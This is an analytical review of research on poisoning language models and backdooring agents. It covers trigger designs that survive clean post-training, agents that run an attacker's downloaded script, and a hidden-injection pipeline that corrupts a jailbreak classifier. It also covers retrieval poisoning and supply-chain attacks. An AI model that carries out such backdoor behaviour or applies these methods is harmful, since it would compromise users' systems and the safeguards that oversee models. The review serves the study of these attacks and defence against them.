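Earlier experiments on poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every combination three times.

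Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the association writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose this low-stakes payload because gibberish is easy to measure in a model fresh from pretraining. A backdoor that produces vulnerable code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training for that task.

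The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and a rise of 50 already means visibly worse writing. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not reliably work on any model. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The smallest model reached about 240, late in its training, while the others ended at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the rise followed nearly the same curve at all four sizes.

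The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's, a share about 22 times as large.

### Why a fixed count differs from a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, an attacker would need the following numbers of documents under three assumptions. The last row applies the same calculation to a corpus far larger than any in the study.

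| Corpus | Attack needs 0.1% of the tokens | Attack needs 0.0035% of the tokens | Attack needs a fixed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million | 208,000 | 250 |

Collecting more data protects a developer only if the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of it. Souly and colleagues argue that a larger corpus helps the attacker because it draws on more places where someone could plant a document.

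In the main experiment, larger models were trained on larger corpora. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution of the poison. Another experiment therefore varied the data while holding the model fixed. It continued the training of a half-trained open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, on mixtures containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Runs trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though the runs with a lower percentage of poison had also been trained on far more clean text.

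They found nearly the same thing when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, this time with a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. A formula they fitted to those results shows how little the clean data mattered. With n training examples in total, β of them poisoned, the success rate S is roughly:

S = 0.86 × n^(−r), where r = 0.86^β

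Each extra poisoned example shrinks r, and as r approaches zero, n stops mattering. By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers caution that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested, so this one describes their data but may not hold outside it.

A plausible explanation is that when a trigger appears only in poisoned documents, clean text contains no counterexamples, however much of it is added. If so, for backdoors with unusual triggers, the number of poisoned documents needed should stay fixed as the dataset grows, but it should not for attacks on behaviour that the clean data also covers.

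Work on degrading poisoning, which aims to make the model worse at everything, points that way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were alike except for the poison, and measured how much worse the poisoned one did on clean text. Their results fit a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

In the formula Δ = Cεᵃ, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the training objective changed smoothly with ε, a would ordinarily be 2, because a clean model is already at a minimum of its error and small changes barely raise it. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and most of the paper is about why. More important here, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. If a corpus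 grows tenfold while the amount of poison stays the same, ε falls tenfold and the damage shrinks by a factor of 10ᵃ. The constants rose with model size in these experiments, so a developer who enlarges both the model and the corpus probably gets less protection than this.

The 250-document result is about backdoors, and is not evidence that 250 bad documents could make a large model generally worse.

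### What further clean training does to a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, before they release it. If this later training used clean data and removed the backdoor, the argument that the flaw becomes part of the model would be much weaker.

Souly and colleagues tested this on the language-switching backdoor. Once it worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training. They tried only three arrangements and drew no general rule from them. In a separate test on Llama, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

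Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, it fell nearly to zero. However, these examples closely resembled the hidden behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can counter it this way only if ordinary post-training happens to train against the same behaviour, as safety training may for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

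Earlier results were also mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived post-training, but one meant to make them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, and survived it better in larger models. The researchers had deliberately inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether an outsider could have planted them through web text.

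### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more serious payload through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned at most 0.1% of it. They then turned each model into an agent that works at a computer's command line. This post-training used only clean data and combined examples of good answers and commands, pairs of better and worse answers on safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Their threat model assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the post-training and controls only the poisoned documents.

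The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary-string trigger is harmless text that occurs naturally at a chosen target, which in this study was any file path containing a particular company's name.

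For each trigger they wrote about 1,000 test prompts and ran each prompt 32 times. Their headline figure counts a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appears in any of the 32 answers. The appendix gives the rate for a single try, which is far lower. These are the results after all the post-training, with 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | Ordinary string, any of 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
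|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An agent that encounters the ordinary-string trigger once therefore produces the attacker's command about half the time. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try figure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a popular agent, but the tries are far from independent. At the rare string's success rate of 1.8% per try, 32 independent tries would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the rare string's successes.

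Post-training on clean data hardly weakened the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-string trigger, the 32-try rate was 92.0% after the first part of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It had been only 30.2% right after pretraining, before the model had learned the format of a conversation. Training the model as an agent gave it the means to carry out the attack. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on command-line test prompts without a trigger, and unpoisoned models never produced it at all.

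The wording of the poison strongly affected how well it worked. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in the style of technical notes. With the ordinary-string trigger at 4 billion parameters, the 32-try rate was 3.2% for the imitation conversations and 92.7% for the plain statements. The researchers suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for. If so, a filter for planted conversations would miss the more effective poison.

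Part of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the tasks used to test them. The researchers tested the ordinary string with requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. They tested the rare string with unrelated jobs, such as searching log files, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The study doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the task.

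Even so, ordinary-string triggers are an exception to NIST's point that a backdoor attacker needs control of both the training data and the later inputs. The victim supplies the trigger when someone at the named company asks the agent for help with a file, so the attack can work even if the attacker has no access to that company. The attacker also doesn't have to guess the exact file path, because the agent acted about as often on paths that were absent from the poisoned documents as on paths that appeared in them.

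### The two studies side by side

People often quote the 250 documents from one study next to the hijacked agent from the other. Neither study showed both at once.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Payload | Gibberish | A command that runs the attacker's script |
| Training between pretraining and the test | None in the main runs | Three stages, all clean |
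| Poison in the main result | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | About 500,000 documents, about 100 million tokens |
| Main result | Worked at every size | 92.7% or 10.5% in 32 tries at 4 billion parameters, by trigger |

Hu and colleagues also tested much less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, one 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Its rate for a single try was 0.07%. The strong result used about 200 times as many documents. With 250 documents, the rate was 0% in all five runs, which covered three model sizes and both triggers.

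The two studies are better compared by tokens than by documents, because documents in the agent study averaged only about 200 tokens. Its 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, so the failures at that number do not contradict the gibberish study's result, which used 420,000. The closer comparison is with the agent study's 2,500 documents, which contained roughly 500,000 tokens. The gibberish study's attack reliably produced gibberish in models of every size, while these 2,500 documents produced the attacker's command about once in 1,400 tries after post-training.

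It is unclear whether a fixed count exists for complex payloads. Three of the runs used 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger, each on a corpus of a different size. The 32-try rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If only the count and the greater susceptibility of larger models mattered, the largest model should have had the highest rate. Dilution in its bigger corpus could explain why it did not, but so could chance, because these were single runs and the repeated runs at 0.1% varied widely. Three copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained in the same way with the ordinary-string trigger, had rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

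A rate of 0.07% per try would matter little if the attacker had to make each try by hand. It would matter more in an agent that encounters the trigger thousands of times a day, where running the attacker's script once could be enough. If the trigger were an ordinary string, it could appear that often in the victim's own work. But the 1.4% came from the rare-string trigger, which somebody has to plant, and the ordinary string had no effect after post-training at similarly low doses.

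### Why ordinary tests miss the flaw

Developers test a model before they release it, but a model with a backdoor can pass because a benchmark contains the trigger only by accident. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the agent study averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right command-line program slightly more often than the clean model did. The poisoned Pythia model from the other study matched its clean version on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

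False facts in training data can also go undetected, and they need no trigger to cause harm. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into the training data of language models. The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the standard benchmarks for medical knowledge. A patient could encounter these errors just by asking about the affected topic. The errors are easier to look for than a backdoor, because a tester only has to ask about that topic and doesn't have to come up with a trigger.

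Attackers also try to hide prompt injections, but an injection planted in an email stays in the mailbox as evidence, and an investigator can replay it. The evidence that a model was poisoned is a few documents among hundreds of millions and a behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose.

### How a flaw spreads to other models

When a developer publishes the parameters of a backdoored model, the same trigger works on every unmodified copy. Many companies also fine-tune a copy for their own purposes. No experiment described here followed a poisoned model into other companies' products, but the results on clean training suggest that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes on customer-service conversations probably has no examples of the trigger in its data, and the agent backdoor survived post-training that included more than 100,000 clean examples.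 However, 100,000 clean examples nearly erased a backdoor from Llama, so fine-tuning will not always leave one intact.

An attack may succeed even if fine-tuning removes the backdoor from most products. If 1,000 products use a poisoned model and the backdoor survives fine-tuning in a tenth of them, one attack still reaches 100 products. But the backdoor causes no loss until it is triggered, and a backdoor aimed at one company's file paths may never affect the other 99 products.

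Companies also use distillation, in which they train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. A flawed teacher can pass on flawed answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that, more surprisingly, a teacher can also pass on traits through data unrelated to those traits. The researchers told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

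If backdoors can spread this way, a company could pick one up from data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and reading the data would not reveal it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a teacher model that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on 90,000 number sequences from the teacher, with no names or French in them, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had never trained on, so the student had learned something like the general rule.

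The effect depends on several conditions, and researchers disagree about some of them:

- **A shared starting point.** In the original experiments, as Dubiński and colleagues report, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between small models with different starting parameters and different data, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the data differed, 19% did, and the typical increase was 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between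 different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.
- **The method of training.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared when they trained a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after training all the parameters of a much smaller model, so the disappearance is not universal.
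- **The surrounding prompt.** Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed after training. In one case a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the instructions it had trained with and in 12.9% with none, against 8.9% for the original model.
- **What the student sees.** The French-speaking student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens at each step, which carry more information than the finished text. A company that distils its own models has those probabilities. Someone who collects another model's answers from the web has only the text.

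An attacker might also use the effect on purpose, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out, since people can't see the relevant patterns when they inspect the data. The conditions above suggest that the attack would work best with a teacher built on the victim's base model, which is feasible when that model's parameters are public. So far, the evidence shows only that a backdoor can be passed on through unrelated data. This is most likely to happen by accident inside a single company, where one generation of a model helps train the next.

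### Whether small models tell us anything about frontier systems

The obvious objection is that attackers don't target 4-billion-parameter research models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises it against the 250-document result, noting that the payload was gibberish and the largest model was much smaller than frontier systems, so the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier system to steal data. The researchers who ran the experiment largely agree. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as inserting vulnerabilities into code and bypassing safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

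Hu and colleagues answer the objection about size by pointing to a trend. At 0.1% poison, the attack grew stronger on average with each increase in model size, for both triggers, and showed no sign of levelling off. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they lacked the resources to check. The averages rise steeply, from 13.1% to 92.7% for the ordinary string. But a trend over three sizes, the largest less than seven times the smallest, is weak evidence about models that are orders of magnitude larger, especially when identical runs differed so much. The poison also stayed at 0.1% of the data throughout, which would be an enormous amount of text in a frontier corpus. The trend would be far more alarming if it held with a fixed number of poisoned examples, but the few runs that tested this were inconclusive.

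The study also left out some of the training that large developers do. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality data, and its effect on poison is unknown. Frontier post-training is also much longer and more varied than the study's. The backdoor's strength barely changed through three stages of clean training, which is some reason to doubt that more would remove it. In other experiments, however, enough clean data weakened backdoors considerably.

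A fixed payload limits the attacker less than the objection suggests, because the one command the agent had to learn fetches a script that the attacker can rewrite at any time, changing the harm without changing the model. The study leaves open whether poison could teach a model to adapt its behaviour to the situation. Hu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program it works on. Such a backdoor would be much harder to catch than an agent that suddenly downloads a script from an unfamiliar server, but none of these studies has shown that pretraining data can plant one.

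The strongest reason for caution may come from Anthropic, which found that a small number of documents can poison a model. Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat favourable to the defender, who acts after the attacker. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting any chosen text into the training set, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer.

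## The case that the two stages cannot be ranked separately

Researchers who survey the whole lifecycle tend to reject the assumption, shared by both cases so far, that an attack belongs to one stage or the other. They see an attacker as looking for a route from a place where outsiders can write to an action that matters, and this route often runs through both stages. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a realistic attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting actions to gain further access. The attack fails if any step fails, so it is hard to say which step was the weak one.

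One argument against ranking the two stages separately is that vulnerabilities in language-model systems are failures of information flow (which text can influence what), provenance (the record of where data came from and who could have changed it), privilege (what the system may do) and state (what it carries over from one step or session to the next). None of these belongs to a single stage. The harm from a planted sentence depends on what the system is allowed to do, so a general danger rating for "poisoning" or "prompt injection" means little. On this view, defenders should secure the path from untrusted data to consequential action.

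Securing each stage separately may also leave open an attack path that runs through several of them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of a document that gets past a retrieval filter, skews a summary, triggers a tool call and then hides the evidence in a report, even though each control works well on its own. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's controls in much the same way.

### A backdoor needs both stages

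A backdoor is the plainest case of a crossing, because it needs poisoned data at one stage and the trigger at the other. Write p for the chance that a backdoor gets into the model and survives training, q for the chance that the trigger then turns up in use during the year, and H for the harm if it does:

expected loss = p × q × H

With invented figures of 2% for p, 10% for q and $5 million for H, the expected loss is $10,000. Halving p by vetting data better reduces the loss to $5,000, and so does halving q by screening inputs. Blocking either stage completely saves the whole $10,000. If each stage is attributed the loss that its defence would prevent, the total is $20,000, twice the expected loss. Because the expected loss is the product of p, q and H, there is no correct way to divide it between data collection and deployment.

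If the trigger is something victims type in their ordinary work, q may be close to 1, but the attack is still not complete until they use the system.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on machines that plan by predicting what will happen around them, describes how a backdoor attack could unfold. Poisoned demonstrations put the backdoor in, a physical object triggers it, the machine predicts a false future and acts on it, and feedback from that action can reinforce the fault. Researchers have measured only parts of this sequence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) covers two measured paths. In BadDreamer, poisoned training pairs make a predictive model leave an object out of the scenes it predicts, and a second model that learns to act from those predictions then plots worse routes. In the other, corrupted inputs to a predictive model distort the practice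 experience it generates, which changes the behaviour of a system trained on it.

Along these paths, heavy damage to the model did not always cause heavy disruption of behaviour, which is a reason to measure the final action. Still, the survey calls the chains "identifiable but bounded". BadDreamer's effect appeared in planned routes that were never driven, and the other attack's effect appeared in simulation.

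### Inputs that become training data

Data also moves from deployment back into training, as when a spam filter retrains on incoming mail or a recommendation system learns from clicks. Each click is then both a use of the live system and training data. O'Reilly's *You created a machine learning application. Now make sure it's secure* describes how a few automated clicks can make a false story trend. The system then recommends the story to real people, whose clicks lead it to recommend the story more.

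The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. O'Reilly treats it as a case of poisoning, in which users gained control of Tay by feeding it racist content, but the record is less clear. Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to, and a press account in the AI Incident Database describes a coordinated effort by users of the message board 4chan to exploit it. If Tay only echoed them, the attack was on the deployed system and did not have to change Tay's parameters.

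The same account reports that Tay also repeated offensive language unprompted. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. That looks like learning, although this single answer could have come from Tay's original training data. In the timeline given by the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), 4chan users trolled Tay from 11:00 on the day of the first thread without poisoning it. Around 16:50 someone found the repeat function by chance, and five minutes later instructions for using it appeared on 4chan. According to the blog, the function did more than make Tay repeat its users' words. Microsoft apologised without explaining how the attack worked, and PCWorld reported only that many people believed Tay both repeated the phrases and learned them.

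Tay is therefore weak evidence that poisoning works, but it does illustrate why the two stages are hard to separate. The same message could have been an attack on the live system, on its training data, or on both, and outsiders still can't tell which.

### Poisoning a defence that learns from attacks

A much better documented case involves Rapid Response, a defence that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 for developers who keep facing new jailbreaks. When a jailbreak gets through, a language model paraphrases it several times, and the developer quickly trains a classifier on the variants to screen requests for harmful content. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked this method in *Rapid Poison*. They say Anthropic uses it among its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

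Their attacker can only submit jailbreaks. The harmless examples in the training set and all the labels are out of reach. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes a jailbreak and hides in it an instruction aimed at a different model, the one that will later paraphrase it.
2. The developer catches the jailbreak, confirms that it is harmful, and adds it to the collection of new attacks. The hidden instruction stays inactive during this check.
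3. The paraphrasing model reads the jailbreak and follows the hidden instruction. It writes texts of the attacker's choosing where it should have written variants.
4. The developer's pipeline labels those texts "unsafe" and trains the classifier on them.
5. The updated classifier goes live with a fault that the attacker designed.

The attack starts as a prompt injection, becomes data poisoning, and causes harm in deployment. In the experiments, the training set held 3,000 ordinary user queries and 3,000 texts generated from 900 jailbreaks. Poisoning 18 of the 900 jailbreaks gave control of up to 1% of the whole set. According to the paper's impact statement, a single input expands into hundreds of poisoned examples, but these figures give an average of a little over three per input.

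One aim was to make the classifier block harmless requests. With 1% of its training data poisoned, it flagged every multiple-choice question as unsafe, while a classifier trained on clean data flagged almost none. When the researchers targeted five academic subjects one at a time, the classifier blocked an average of 77.8% of questions in the target subject and 4.7% in the others. An attack like this could make the service useless to a company whose customers all work in one field, while almost no one else noticed a problem.

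Huang and colleagues achieved the other aim, getting the classifier to pass harmful requests, even though everything the attacker adds is labelled "unsafe". They took harmless queries that mention a theme, such as a well-known fictional world, deleted the theme, and had the remainder enter the training set as unsafe. The training set then contained similar queries labelled safe when the theme was present and unsafe when it was missing. They think the classifier learned to treat the theme as a sign of safety. When references to the fictional world were added to harmful requests, it missed 87% of them, compared with 6% for a clean classifier. With another theme, the miss rate was 96%. Jailbreaks rewritten around the fictional world got through 55% of the time.

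Two defences helped. The first used a language model to screen each jailbreak before it was paraphrased. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the unpoisoned jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones, so an attacker would have to submit about 175 to get 18 through. The second used MetaSecAlign, an injection-resistant model, to do the paraphrasing. In the one attack tested this way, on questions about professional law, the share of harmless questions blocked fell from 98% to zero. But the hidden instructions were fixed and handwritten, and MetaSecAlign had already failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. MetaSecAlign, the more successful defence in this test, was a deployment defence applied in the data pipeline.

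None of this shows that anyone could poison Anthropic's classifier. The researchers attacked Meta's open classifier, Llama Guard 4, and used Google's Gemini to paraphrase because other leading models refused the task. They also assumed that the attacker's jailbreaks would make up 2% of those collected. Whether 18 submissions would make up 2% in a real system depends on how many jailbreaks the developer collects.

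### Poisoned documents and memories

An attacker can also corrupt data that a system consults but never trains on, as happened in EchoLeak. A retrieval store can hold thousands of documents from outside, and a false one takes effect the next time a search returns it. The model's parameters stay the same, as in an evasion attack, but the attacker plants material in advance and waits, as in a poisoning attack.

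A planted document doesn't need to contain instructions to mislead an agent. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested agents that analyse software vulnerabilities and look up public write-ups of how other people exploited them. The researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes writing each fake, which read like a real account of solving the problem but contained a false claim, such as that a certain protection blocks the attack. They counted the poisoning as successful when the agent's plan depended on that claim.

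On 11 real vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim in all three well-documented cases, which included the notorious Log4Shell flaw of 2021. It adopted the claim in seven of the eight cases that became public after its training data ended. In the eighth, it knew enough about the software to reject a claim that an earlier model had accepted. Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent can check the claim against:

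| Evidence available to the agent | What happened to the false claim |
|---|---|
| Source code or settings that contradict it | Almost always rejected |
| Only the model's own knowledge | Depended on the model |
| Neither | Almost always adopted |

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it independently, because they assigned the real vulnerabilities to these levels partly by whether the agent adopted the claim. They also aimed the false claims about recent vulnerabilities at behaviour that the agent couldn't check from the public description. In tests of the complete system, they removed correct write-ups where necessary so that the false one had no competition. Seven out of eight is therefore close to a worst case, though it may be realistic in the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, when few people have written about it and the agent most needs outside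 help.

The size of the store gives little protection. The test store held 8,651 write-ups, but a search returns only the few most relevant, so thousands of accurate documents on other subjects do nothing to dilute a false one. Clean training text may likewise do nothing to dilute a backdoor with a rare trigger.

When the agent was told to separate claims it could check from those it couldn't, adoption fell from 100% to about zero on five practice challenges where it had source code to fall back on. Retrieving several documents on the same question also helped when a correct one existed. Park and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by publishing several false write-ups that agree, though they did not try this.

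Many agents save notes from one session for use in later ones, so an injection that plants a false note can affect tasks the user starts weeks later. This weakens the objection that a deployment attack ends with the session. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting each memory to one user, one task and a set period, and say that recovering from some incidents will mean finding and quarantining bad memories. They describe such attacks but do not measure their success rate.

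### Model files, software packages and stolen credentials

The weakest point may lie outside both stages. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories argue that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate the research literature.

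Most of their examples are real incidents. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files used a common format that can run code as it loads, so opening one could give an attacker control of the user's computer. People were still finding such files there a year later. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, and the standard installer installed the public version instead. The package collected user names, system settings and private files and sent them to the attackers.

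These attacks target the computer and don't change the model's decisions. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) makes the same distinction between malicious model files and poisoning. It warns that protections applied when a file loads can create a false sense of security, and its threat model also covers files whose attacks run during later use or further training. A company deciding what to worry about should probably include such files, though someone asking only how an attacker can corrupt a model's answers might reasonably leave them out.

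Other attacks do change the model between training and use. Developers often compress a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression triggers the attack, so that the model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once compressed.

Stolen credentials can give an attacker access to both stages, because many companies collect data, train models and deploy them on a single platform. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of such platforms, criticizes most earlier surveys for treating the stages as independent even though they share infrastructure. It cites IBM research on widely used platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's, which found that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models. In the ShadowRay attacks, which the survey dates to September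 2023, missing authentication let attackers take over computing resources and steal data.

Smith and Ingram's comparison holds only if the attacker already has access to the system, and getting access is usually the hard part. A prompt injection needs only an email address, but the torchtriton attackers didn't have to break in either, because they could upload a package with the same name as a PyTorch dependency.

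### Whether a defender can still rank the links

Although some attacks cross between the two stages, many involve only one. The attacks in the 2025 Gray Swan contest all targeted deployed models, and jailbreaking an ordinary chatbot doesn't require tampering with its training data. Researchers have also done little to measure how much crossing stages adds to an attack. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* that attacks can strengthen one another. In one test on an image classifier, using adversarial examples in a membership inference attack raised the attack's accuracy from 66.4% to 85.1%. But they combined only attacks on deployed models and deliberately left out poisoning and backdoors.

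Even when an attack does span both stages, a defender can rank defences by how much loss they prevent per dollar. Suppose the backdoor has an expected loss of $10,000. Better vetting of data would cut p by 20% and cost $1,000, while screening inputs would cut q by 5% and cost $100. Vetting would then save $2,000, or $2 for every dollar spent, and screening would save $500, or $5 for every dollar. The defender should pay for screening first, even though, as the lifecycle argument shows, nobody can say how much of the loss belongs to each stage.

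Ranking the two stages requires comparable measurements, which are scarce. *Towards Safe World Models* cautions that attack budgets can't be compared unless the attackers have similar permissions, knowledge and numbers of queries. For example, there is no common unit for comparing 18 poisoned jailbreaks with 800 search queries.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept that defenders must set priorities. They propose scoring each deployment by its exposure, how feasible an attack is, the possible impact, how mature its defences are, and how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident. They don't specify how to combine these factors into a score. They also rate five of their seven typical deployments "high", so a defender with several systems gets little help in deciding which to protect first.

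People who decline to rank the two stages still tend, in practice, to favour controls at deployment. They put most weight on limits outside the model, such as narrow permissions and human approval for actions that are hard to undo. This fits the lifecycle view, because many paths from untrusted data pass through the same few tool calls. A limit there can contain a backdoor, an injected email or a false document, even if nobody detects it.

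Such limits do nothing when the model's answer is itself the harm. A classifier that lets jailbreaks through or a medical model that repeats a planted falsehood makes no tool call for anyone to block. For those systems, the defender has to stop the attack at an earlier step. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) warns that attackers may respond by moving to phases that others have attacked less. However, the alternatives can work less well for the attacker. Huang and colleagues had less success when they tried poisoning the classifier without hidden instructions.

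## Whether an outsider can get poisoned data into a training set

The experiments used to argue that data collection is the most vulnerable stage began with poisoned data already in the corpus. Souly and colleagues added it themselves, and Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker's documents reach the corpus and land at random positions in it. Such experiments measure how poisoned data affects a model trained on it, but they don't show that an outsider could get it into the corpus.

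People who think deployment is the weaker stage can point to this gap, since a prompt injection needs only the victim's email address. Their opponents usually reply, correctly, that developers train on the open web, where anyone can publish. But developers throw away most of what they collect, and the attacker has no say in what they keep. In the talk slides *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) made a similar complaint about his field. He counted some 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning but almost no real attacks, and pointed to researchers' habit of studying how much damage an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry it out.

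### Expired domains and timed edits

The paper behind the talk, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), is the founding study of whether outsiders can get poisoned data into a training set. They set aside the effects of poisoned data, which hundreds of papers had already covered, and found two ways to guarantee that an outsider's data would end up in a well-known dataset.

The first exploits the way people share very large image collections. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Domain registrations lapse, and anyone can buy an expired domain, so an address that held a harmless picture when the maintainers listed it may belong to someone else by the time a user visits. The new owner can then serve any picture under the old caption.

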